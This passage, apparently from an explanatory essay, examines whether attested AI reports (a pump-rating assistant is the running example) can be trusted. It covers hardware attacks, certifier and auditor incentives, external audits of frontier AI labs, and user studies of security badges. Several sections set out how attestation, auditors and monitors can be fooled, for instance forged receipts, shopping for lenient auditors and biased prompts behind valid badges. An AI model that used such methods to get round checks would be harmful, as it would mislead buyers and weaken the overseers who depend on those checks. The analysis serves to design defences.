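The buyer could also require two machines, with chips from different vendors, to produce the same report. One sound machine is then enough to block a forged "good". If each signature is sound with probability 0.6 and the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so at least one is sound 84 percent of the time. That can be enough for a sale when a single signature would not be.

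The weak point of using two machines is that they may not be independent. A seller that owns both and can break one can probably break the other, since TEE.fail works on both Intel and AMD systems, and c would then stay at 0.6. Having different custodians therefore matters more than having different chips. The machines also need a shared random seed, and preferably the whole-number arithmetic used in zero-knowledge proofs, or machines that haven't been tampered with will sometimes give different results. If the model is closed, each additional host that holds the weights is also another place they could leak from.

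Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the problem of physical access. They are slow, so a seller might sign every report in hardware and generate proofs for only a random few.

Such a sample raises c for unchecked reports only if the penalty for getting caught is large. If the seller earns $100 from each forgery and has to prove one report in a thousand, the penalty for failing must exceed $100,000 to make forgery unprofitable. The buyer would need a contract or a regulator to impose that penalty.

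Better chips are also possible in principle. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on hardware that regenerates its key from tiny physical variations in the silicon instead of storing it. Probing the chip tends to destroy those variations. Developing the signing component alone is a four-year programme.

### Weaknesses in the signatures themselves

All of these hardware remedies assume that nobody can forge a signature without the key. The joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026 casts some doubt on this. It describes weaknesses that have always existed in the underlying mathematics of some widely used cryptography, so patching particular products would not fix them. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public, but both have brought forward their move to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

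The effect on attestation is unknown because the companies have not named the algorithms. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms in current use, but declined to identify them, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Outsiders also do not know whether the findings break the affected standards or only weaken them, as Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*.

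On 7 December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) summarised a New York Times report, based on unnamed sources, that the flaw is in elliptic curve cryptography. The site labels the story a rumour. The report fits Valsorda's reading of the US government's advice, a reading Hurst considers possible but unproven. If the report is right, the receipts and connection keys that use 256-bit curves are at risk. Valsorda suggests that larger curves and RSA might serve as a stopgap, and that few organisations may be able to afford an attack at present.

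A practical attack on a signature scheme would be much worse for the buyer than TEE.fail. The seller would not need to touch the machine, so keeping it in a guarded data centre would not help. Revoking individual keys would not help either, because the attacker could also forge signatures under the replacements. Requiring two vendors would help only if their chips used different signature schemes. Such an attack would also strengthen the case for hash-based zero-knowledge proofs, because pairing-based cryptography, which is built on elliptic curves, is on the list of algorithms that the US government wants operators to look for.

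Replacing the signatures could take years if the algorithm is built into the hardware. Hurst advises equipment buyers to ask vendors how they would change the algorithm a device uses to check its firmware, because the change may require replacing the circuit board.

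## The incentives of chip vendors, auditors and certifiers

Even if the chips and signature schemes are sound, the buyer still has to trust several organisations, none of which works for the buyer.

| Who vouches | What for | Who usually pays them | What they gain by being lax | What they lose if exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The signing key belongs to a genuine chip | Cloud and AI companies that buy chips | Lower design costs, goodwill from large customers and governments | Sales to customers who want secure computing |
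| Cloud provider | The machine is in a guarded building | The seller that rents it | Lower security costs, a customer kept | Customers across its whole business |
| Approver of the reference value | The program with this hash behaves properly | The seller, which may also be the approver | A fee for little work | Future fees |
| Tester of the model | The published error rates | The seller | A fee for little work, repeat business | Future fees |

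A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to believe the chip maker and the cloud provider, but not the approver or the tester.

A pump seller is unlikely to corrupt a large cloud company, because the company would be risking its whole business for one small customer. An auditing firm with a handful of clients is easier to corrupt. Chip makers may lose few sales over weak attestation, because most customers choose chips for speed. Intel and AMD both declined to fix the vulnerabilities behind the physical attacks of 2025.

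Some chip makers also have financial ties to AI companies whose reports their keys could authenticate. In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company. A month later NVIDIA agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

### What an honest certifier chooses to reveal

A certifier can be honest and still tell buyers very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, shows that in a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum standard, and can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

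Suppose pumps are graded 1 to 5, each grade is equally common, and buyers will pay a price equal to the grade they expect. The certifier tests every pump but certifies only that its grade is at least 1. If every seller gets a certificate, certified pumps sell for the average grade, 3. Buyers would suspect a seller without a certificate of hiding a 1, and would pay only 1. The certifier can therefore charge 2, and every seller pays, although buyers learn nothing from the certificate.

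If the certificate gave the exact grade, the certifier's best fee would be 1.5, and only sellers of pumps graded 3, 4 or 5 would pay it. The certifier would earn 0.9 per seller in the market, less than half of what it earns from the uninformative certificate.

The same incentive affects the choice of error rate in the running example. A seller with an accurate pipeline makes a sale half the time, and a seller whose pipeline also praises one bad pump in three makes a sale two-thirds of the time. At a profit of $100 a sale, certification is worth $50 per customer to the first seller and $67 to the second, so a certifier paid by sellers can charge more for the laxer standard. Buyers would pay only for the accurate standard, because the laxer one leaves them with no gain on average.

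Stahl and Strausz (2012), in *Certification in Concentrated Markets*, argue that the better-informed party, normally the seller, should commission the certificate. A seller's request signals quality, whereas a buyer's request works as an inspection. They find that social welfare is higher when the seller initiates. Even if the seller decides whether to seek a certificate, someone else could pick the certifier and set the standard.

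Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full revelation. For example, a rival certifier could win business from the seller of a grade 5 pump by offering to prove the pump's exact grade.

### How much a certifier has to lose

Competition among certifiers looks less attractive once they can take bribes. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) models customers who discover a product's true quality after using it and never again trust a certifier that lied. The certifier therefore weighs one bribe against all its future fees.

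Suppose a certifier earns 1 a year from honest work and has a discount factor of 0.9, meaning that it values each year's income at 90 percent of the previous year's. Its future income is worth

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9

so a bribe on top of this year's fee is tempting only if it exceeds 9. Doubling the certifier's profit raises the threshold to 18.

One false approval of an AI pipeline covers every report the pipeline produces until the certificate expires, so a seller can afford to pay a large bribe for it. If the approval brings 10,000 extra sales at $100 each, the seller could offer up to $1 million. An auditor that earns $20,000 a year from each of 50 clients would risk future income worth $9 million by accepting, so it should refuse. An auditor with five such clients would risk only $900,000, which is less than the bribe.

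Strausz's full model shows how fees and competition matter. Quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and buyers who know a product's quality pay exactly that amount. If the certifier charges f, sellers with quality of at least 2f buy a certificate. The rest sell for f, their average quality. One of them would pay up to 1 − f for a false certificate of top quality. If testing is free and the certifier gets the full value of any bribe, a certifier with a discount factor of 0.9 stays honest when

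9 × (1 − 2f) × f ≥ 1 − f

The left side is the value of the certifier's future profit, since a share 1 − 2f of sellers pay the fee. The condition holds for fees between about 0.13 and 0.42, so a certifier that charges less than 0.13 cannot be trusted. If two certifiers split the work equally, each has half as much future profit to lose, so the 9 becomes 4.5 and no fee keeps them honest.

Strausz concludes that honest certification is a natural monopoly, and that price competition leaves one certifier charging the lowest fee at which it stays honest. By the same reasoning, an outside certifier can be more believable than a seller, because it would be risking its income from all its clients for a bribe it can collect from only one at a time.

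Bribes can take forms other than cash. Strausz notes that the accounting firm Andersen allegedly received lucrative other business from Enron in return for approving its accounts. The US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 then separated auditing from consulting. Strausz warns that this could backfire because auditors would have less future income to lose if they took a bribe. But consulting contracts are also a convenient way to pay a bribe, so the net effect is unclear.

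A certifier can also be lax without being bribed. In 2002 the German government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle because a laboratory, mainly to cut costs, had carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE (mad cow disease).

The most doubtful assumption for AI is that customers always discover a false certificate. A buyer whose pump fails after four years may blame bad luck, and nobody may ever trace a model's biased reports to a careless test. If customers discover a false certificate only one time in three, the threshold in the first calculation drops from 9 to 3.

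### Credit ratings when the issuer pays

The best evidence on certifiers whose clients pay them comes from credit-rating agencies, which assess how likely a bond is to default. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) studies a period in the 1970s when Moody's was already charging bond issuers and Standard & Poor's was still charging investors. Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's also started charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The increase occurred only for bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where the agency had the most to gain from generous ratings.

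More competition seems to have made credit ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became less useful for predicting defaults. This fits Strausz's argument better than Lizzeri's.

Issuers could also shop for ratings by asking several agencies for a preliminary opinion and publishing only the best. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) found that complex mortgage-related securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later than those rated by several. This is consistent with shopping, although other differences between the securities could contribute.

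Shopping among certifiers works even if they are all honest. If three auditors each mistakenly approve one bad pipeline in three, and their mistakes are independent, a seller that tries all three will get a bad pipeline approved by at least one of them about 70 percent of the time, the same rate as with three hidden runs.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that changing auditors' incentives can work. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Many factories there had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions.

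The researchers randomly placed 233 of 473 factories under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Technicians repeated a random sample of each auditor's measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

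Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The factories also cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement was not due only to some auditors being more honest than others.

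The experiment tested the rules together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Applying the rules to AI also requires something like the technicians' second measurement. For the pump assistant, a second auditor could run the same attested pipeline on new pumps of known quality. Back-checks are much harder when the question is whether a model would ever deceive its developer.

### Who audits the frontier laboratories

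Developers of the most capable AI models currently choose their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did under the old rules. These audits cover safety, not the accuracy of product reports, but similar firms may one day certify both.

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which creates no legal duties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

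The companies agreed in December to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Desai (2026) notes in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore meet its promise by hiring a firm that helped design the controls, or by agreeing to a very narrow audit. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

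OpenAI has given the most detail about its arrangements. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

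Apollo Research has negotiated some protection in its terms with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish a finding based on conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

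These terms let readers see some of what is missing, much as a run log lets a buyer notice a missing result. But OpenAI still controls the access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes that access as apparently much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. OpenAI has also published the areas it wants assessors to examine and the principles they should follow, including time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

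Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give outside evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to that of employees. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings it disliked. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes the legal scholar Lilian Edwards, who calls placing auditors alongside employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and too understaffed to be a real check, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. As evidence of this closeness, Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

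Rules on conflicts of interest can miss such ties. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has an independence standard, AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard overlooks pending job offers and does not require an evaluator's donors to disclose stakes in AI companies. The standard also cannot stop evaluators from softening a report to be invited back. In Strausz's terms, a job offer is a bribe, and the prospect of future access turns the auditor's future income into a reason to please the company.

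In Strausz's model, reputation discourages dishonesty because a dishonest certifier loses future work when customers stop trusting its certificates. But if the company picks the auditor and customers rarely discover errors, the auditor may instead lose future work by being honest.

### What a government could ask of a chip maker

Chip makers face pressure from governments as well as customers. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains that anyone able to certify a hardware key could in principle produce valid attestations for any software, without having the chip. A government could order the vendor to certify one extra key, then use that key to sign a report with any approved measurement, without attaching equipment to a server. It could also ask the vendor to leave a weakness unfixed or to keep a stolen key off the revocation list.

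Governments have put both open and secret pressure on technology companies. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write and sign software that would weaken the protection on a locked iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after getting into the phone another way. Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments around the world, secretly belonged to American and West German intelligence from 1970, and many of its machines had deliberate weaknesses.

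AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American companies, and in August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel. These facts don't show that a vendor has ever issued a false attestation key. A pump buyer can reasonably ignore the risk, because no government would risk exposing a false key for the sake of a pump sale. The risk matters far more if rival states use attestation to check each other's AI systems. Gloria Z thinks relying only on vendors from one country would probably be unacceptable in that case.

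### Requiring several signatures

One remedy is to require approval from more than one organisation. If two auditors each have future income worth 9, a seller has to pay more than 18 to corrupt both, while a false approval is worth no more to the seller. The corruption is also more likely to be discovered when a second auditor is involved.

Having several parties vouch for software and models is easy, since any number of auditors can sign the same hash. It is harder for chips, because each vendor certifies only its own. The buyer could require matching reports from two vendors' machines, or a chip could carry a second key that another organisation certifies. If that organisation and the vendor were in different countries, no single government could order both to cheat.

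Several signatures help only if the signers have different motives. Two auditors that depend on the same client or donor may both be lenient. The buyer also has to name the signers in advance, because under a rule that accepts any two of ten auditors, the seller could shop for the two most lenient. Requiring every signer to agree prevents this, but lets any one of them block an honest seller.

Open chip designs could reduce how much buyers have to trust each vendor. Gloria Z names OpenTitan and Caliptra, two projects that publish designs for a chip's security components. Outsiders can look for deliberate weaknesses in a published design, but the design doesn't show whether the factory kept a copy of the chip's keys.

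### Logs that expose a false approval

If a public log of approvals and certified keys raised the chance of discovery from one in three to two in three, the smallest tempting bribe in the earlier calculation would rise from 3 to 6.

Website certificates show that this can work. The companies that issue them are paid by the websites they vouch for, so they have the same conflict of interest. In 2015 Google discovered through public logs that Symantec, one of the largest issuers, had created certificates for Google's own domains without permission. After further problems emerged, Google decided that its Chrome browser would stop accepting Symantec's certificates. Symantec sold its certificate business in 2017.

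The penalty was credible because Google could enforce it for everyone who used its browser. Attestation has no equally powerful enforcer. Chip makers also have less reason to fear rejection, because rejecting every AMD or Intel key would disable a large share of the world's confidential servers. Those servers would take years to replace, whereas websites could switch to another issuer within days.

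A log also needs people who check it. An entry shows that an auditor approved a hash, but only a new review or test can show that the approval was wrong. Outsiders could rebuild only 10 of the 115 deployments that Wilde and colleagues examined, so many false approvals of software could go undetected even in a perfect log.

### Liability, assignment and payment

*Buying Truth in a Competitive Market*, by Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston, finds that increasing certifiers' liability for false approvals can reduce the trust that outsiders can place in certificates. In the model, this happens when organisations need a certificate almost whatever it costs. Liability for the organisation that made the false statement strongly deters such statements and increases trust. The companies that signed the White House accord have roughly this need for a certificate, because they have promised to hire an auditor.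 The result suggests holding the pump seller liable for misleading reports first, and the auditor second.

Random assignment and central payment address the problem more directly, because a company cannot reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract. A product regulator could assign auditors to pump sellers much as Duflo and colleagues did with factories. Assignment would be harder for frontier AI because few organisations have the necessary skills, and choosing among four evaluators adds little randomness. Central payment also would not stop a company from offering an auditor a job.

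Random assignment also weakens the reward for a good reputation, because an auditor gets work whether or not buyers trust it. Back-checks therefore have to give auditors a reason to be honest, with those who fail excluded from future assignments. As in Strausz's model, the central fee must be high enough to make exclusion a significant financial loss.

A single industry body could run such a scheme. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea, suggesting a US-led organisation similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. The industry funds FINRA, but an individual broker cannot replace it with a more lenient examiner.

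A single certification body would end shopping for lenient certifiers, and would fit Strausz's finding that honest certification favours concentration. But it would also be the monopoly in Lizzeri's model, with a reason to publish only that a subject passed. Its rules would therefore have to require it to publish error rates, and its members should not be able to repeal those rules by vote.

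## What ordinary users can check and what they infer

Accurate, published error rates help only buyers who look them up or whose software does it for them. The table shows what a full check of one attested pump report involves.

| Step | What software can do | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the hashes of the question and answer | Everything, if it has the exact bytes | Nothing |
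| Check the signatures, nonce and chip certificates | Everything | Which chip makers to accept and how old the firmware may be |
| Connect the measurement to source code | Rebuild the program and compare | Whether the source code behaves properly |
| Connect the model and prompt to a test | Look up the hashes | Whether the tester is honest and the test resembles the buyer's question |
| Look for other runs | Search the run log | What a missing result means |
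| Decide whether to buy | Apply Bayes's rule | How common bad pumps are and what one would cost |

Software finishes the first two steps in moments, but the third is much harder. Wilde and colleagues note that reading and compiling the source code takes more time and expertise than most end users have, and that most of the deployments they examined could not be rebuilt.

Software can apply a judgement only after someone has made it. After an update, a buyer who refuses the unapproved version gets no report, so a buyer in a hurry has a reason to accept that version without examining it.

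### Leaving the check to someone else

A user's device can refuse any server that fails the check. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system that works this way, launched in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple records each release of the server software in a public log. In a passage that ComputerBase reproduces, Apple explains that the device encrypts the request's key only for servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log. A server running unlisted software therefore cannot read the request, and the user does not have to do anything.

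Apple also promised to publish the software image of every production build (Willison, *11th June 2024*, 2024). Researchers can inspect these releases, check that the log is consistent and run a release on a Mac (MacRumors, *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities*, 2024). But Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish it, so devices may rely on a version that no outsider has examined.

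In June 2026 Apple announced that the system would also run in Google's data centres. Apple Must's *Apple confirms Private Cloud Compute now works on Google’s cloud* quotes Apple's head of security engineering, who said the core requirements had not changed. The new servers use Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. In July, InfoQ (2026) described the expansion as a preview that would grow over the summer while Apple kept its own servers running. Apple planned to update its security guide later in the year.

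Users of Private Cloud Compute still have to trust Apple, which makes the device, writes the software that does the checking and decides which releases enter the log. For requests that go to Google's data centres, they also rely on chips made by other companies. In *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a developer asks Apple what evidence users can get about where it processed a particular request.

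The provider's own app or library can also do the check, as WhatsApp does for Meta's servers. This is circular, because the company under suspicion also supplies the checker. It still offers some protection if everyone gets the same app, since a researcher can take the app apart and find out whether it rejects bad evidence. A website offers less protection, because it can send different code to each visitor. The pump seller's page, for example, could display a green tick next to a report without verifying a receipt.

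The checker could instead come from a third party with little interest in whether a pump sells, such as a browser maker. The browser would still need a list of approved versions, and the user would have to trust whoever maintained it.

Wilde and colleagues suggest that a few skilled users could examine the source code, rebuild the program and publish the verified measurements for everyone else. Users would then have to trust these experts, and the software that checks measurements against their list, instead of the provider. The experts would have to repeat the work after every update, and someone would have to pay them. If the seller paid, that would bring back the conflict of interest that affects auditors.

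### What explanations teach people

Most people will probably check nothing themselves and rely on the explanation that comes with the product. McCall, Carreira and colleagues (2026), in *You do understand that people don't trust technology?*, tested how well such explanations work. They collected 36 existing explanations of TEEs from companies, the press, research papers and forums, and wrote 12 short ones based on the common themes.

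Every version introduced a TEE as a way to run programs securely. Some added that it uses a protected area of the computer, and others that it works even if the rest of the computer is untrustworthy. The next sentence described isolation in either technical or plain language. Half the versions ended with a specific threat that a TEE protects against, malicious software elsewhere on the computer.

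The 966 participants, all crowdworkers in the United States, each took one of two surveys. They imagined joining a medical study or buying a smart home device, and read that a TEE would protect their data. They then answered true-or-false questions, on which random guessing would score 50 percent. In the first survey, participants correctly answered 86.5 percent of the questions about what a TEE does and 71.5 percent of those about its limits.

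| Statement | Correct answer | Participants who got it right |
|---|---|---|
| A member of the public can access your data | False | 96.7% |
| A member of the research or development team can access your data | True | 87.2% |
| A member of that team could steal your data and sell it | True | 57.2% |
| The TEE ensures that the project achieves its aim | False | 61.1% |

The wording of the last statement varied with the scenario. 82.2 percent rejected the claim that an AI tool's diagnoses would always be correct, but only 54.1 percent rejected the claim that a voice assistant would always recognise the user's voice. Believing a claim of this kind is the mistake that would harm a pump buyer most.

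Explanations helped people most when they used plain language and named specific threats. When the threat was named, the share of people who knew that a malicious program could not reach the data rose from 74 to 88 percent. With plain language, the share who knew that unrelated staff had no access rose from 89 to 95 percent. People mostly learned what they were told directly and were much worse at working out the rest.

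More information sometimes made participants' answers less accurate. In the second survey, some participants also got a list of frequently asked questions. Among those without the list, 70.4 percent knew that an insider could steal the data, compared with 60.1 percent of those who had to view the list and 54.8 percent of those who could choose to open it. But few of the differences on questions about limits were statistically significant in individual scenarios.

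The list also doubled the share who rejected the statement "We cannot be sure that a TEE is configured correctly", from 36 percent to 72 percent among those who had to view it. McCall and colleagues count rejection as the right answer, because attestation can verify the configuration. But attestation can do so only if the verifier has a trustworthy reference value, which the list did not mention.

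None of this had much effect on what people were willing to do. In the first survey, between 20 and 22.4 percent said they would definitely join the study or buy the device, depending on the scenario, and the choice of explanation made no significant difference. In the second, 80.3 percent of those with some information about TEEs said the TEE made them feel their data was safe, compared with 52.3 percent of those without any, but they were no more willing to take part. Many worried about things a TEE can't change, such as who was on the team and whether it needed so much data.

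### Why an earlier study found more comfort

Musale and Lee (2023), in *Trust TEE?*, reported that TEEs make people significantly more comfortable. They asked 1,049 American adults how acceptable it would be for a smart speaker or camera to share data under various conditions. Of these, 510 considered systems with TEEs after watching a short video about them, and 539 considered ordinary systems. Ideally, the survey version each participant received would have been chosen at random.

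Average comfort was higher with TEEs in most situations, especially when the data went to law enforcement. But when Musale and Lee compared the two groups directly, they found no statistically significant difference, either for data about the device's owner or for data about other people in the home. TEEs did not change how people felt about storing data indefinitely.

In several situations, participants were less comfortable with small companies' devices than with those of established companies when the devices lacked TEEs, but there was no significant gap when the devices had them. If the same is true of AI reports, an unknown pump seller has more to gain from advertising attestation than a well-known one, whether or not its pipeline deserves the trust.

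The 202 participants who watched the TEE video and answered all three questions about it correctly were more comfortable than the other viewers. Understanding may not have caused this difference, since people who paid closer attention may also differ in other ways.

McCall and colleagues attribute the different findings mainly to method. They asked about overall willingness and safety, while Musale and Lee asked about specific conditions for sharing data. McCall and colleagues add that TEEs do not address many of people's privacy concerns. The comparison groups also differed. Everyone in McCall and colleagues' surveys read that a TEE would protect the data, so the surveys measured the effect of explaining a TEE rather than the effect of having one. Both studies could therefore be right. Neither study tested whether people would believe an AI's report about a product.

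### What the browser padlock showed

The padlock that browsers long displayed next to a web address is the closest precedent for an attestation badge. It meant that the connection was encrypted and that the site controlled the address, but a fraudulent shop could have one too. The US government site that hosts a copy of *Trust TEE?* still tells visitors that a lock means they have "safely connected" to the site, which is true but easy to read as a broader promise.

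In 2023 Google reported that only 11 percent of participants in its research understood the padlock's precise meaning. Nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, displayed it. Google replaced the padlock in Chrome with a neutral settings icon that year.

People also fail to notice when such signs are missing. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter and colleagues asked bank customers to log in to their bank's website and removed the security signs one by one. Everyone still entered their password when the signs of encryption disappeared. When the personal image that the bank used to identify itself also disappeared, 23 of the 25 participants using their own accounts still entered theirs. The laboratory setting may have made them less cautious than usual.

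A later field experiment avoids that objection. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson and colleagues at Google, 2019) studied a label that named the company behind a website after an outside firm had verified the company's identity. Removing the label from Chrome did not change most measures of users' behaviour.

A buyer who reads too much into a badge can be worse off than one who ignores it. Suppose buyers take a badge on a "good" report to mean that the pump is good. The seller can then use the favourable prompt from the earlier example, which praises every pump, and attach a valid receipt that covers only the model and the output. Every pump sells, and a buyer's average payoff is

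1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−3) = −1

compared with 0 for walking away. The seller does even better than under full commitment, where two pumps in three sell, because the limit of 2/3 applies only if buyers interpret the report correctly.

### Buyers who do not distrust silence

Buyers should also treat a missing badge as bad news, since unravelling works only if they do. Jin and colleagues tested this in a laboratory game. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the number. The sender earned more for a higher guess, and the receiver for a more accurate one.

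Theory predicts that senders will reveal every number except perhaps 1. In practice, they revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback. Senders' expectations about receivers were accurate on average and strongly related to how much the senders withheld.

The pumps graded 1 to 5 show why even partly trusting buyers matter. Suppose that every seller has a report and that orders are proportional to the grade a buyer expects. If 60 percent of buyers assume that a silent seller's pump is average, a 3, and the rest work out what silence means, sellers with a 1 or 2 stay silent. Their orders then match an expected grade of

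0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.4

which is more than either would get by showing its report. The trusting buyers expect a 3 and get 1.5 on average.

Attestation may not help such buyers. If sellers have accurate reports in the earlier market where 90 percent of pumps are good, a buyer who refuses silent sellers earns 0.9 on average. A buyer who buys from everyone earns 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, the same as without attestation.

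Feedback could teach buyers to be more suspicious, but a household that buys a pump every ten years gets very little feedback. A column at VoxEU argues that policymakers should help customers understand what a seller's silence may mean. Since 2018 Chrome has labelled unencrypted sites "Not secure", so users no longer have to notice a missing padlock. A shopping site could similarly write "This seller has not shown its report" beside a product, and a purchasing program could reject the product automatically. Such a warning would be unfair to honest sellers while many still had no way to produce a report.

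### When only a few buyers check

Buyers who never check a receipt can still benefit from those who do. If a seller shows the same false badge to 500 customers and each has a 1 percent chance of checking it, the probability that at least one does is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3 percent

When some people check reports, they protect the others only if whoever discovers a fake can warn them or get the seller punished. Their checks also do little for the first few customers, or for a single buyer the seller targets with a forged report.

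The seller must also be unable to tell which buyers will check. If only checking software sends a nonce, the seller can run the approved pipeline for buyers whose software sends one and show everyone else a false badge. Browsers and apps could prevent this by sending a nonce with every request, even when they will not check the reply.
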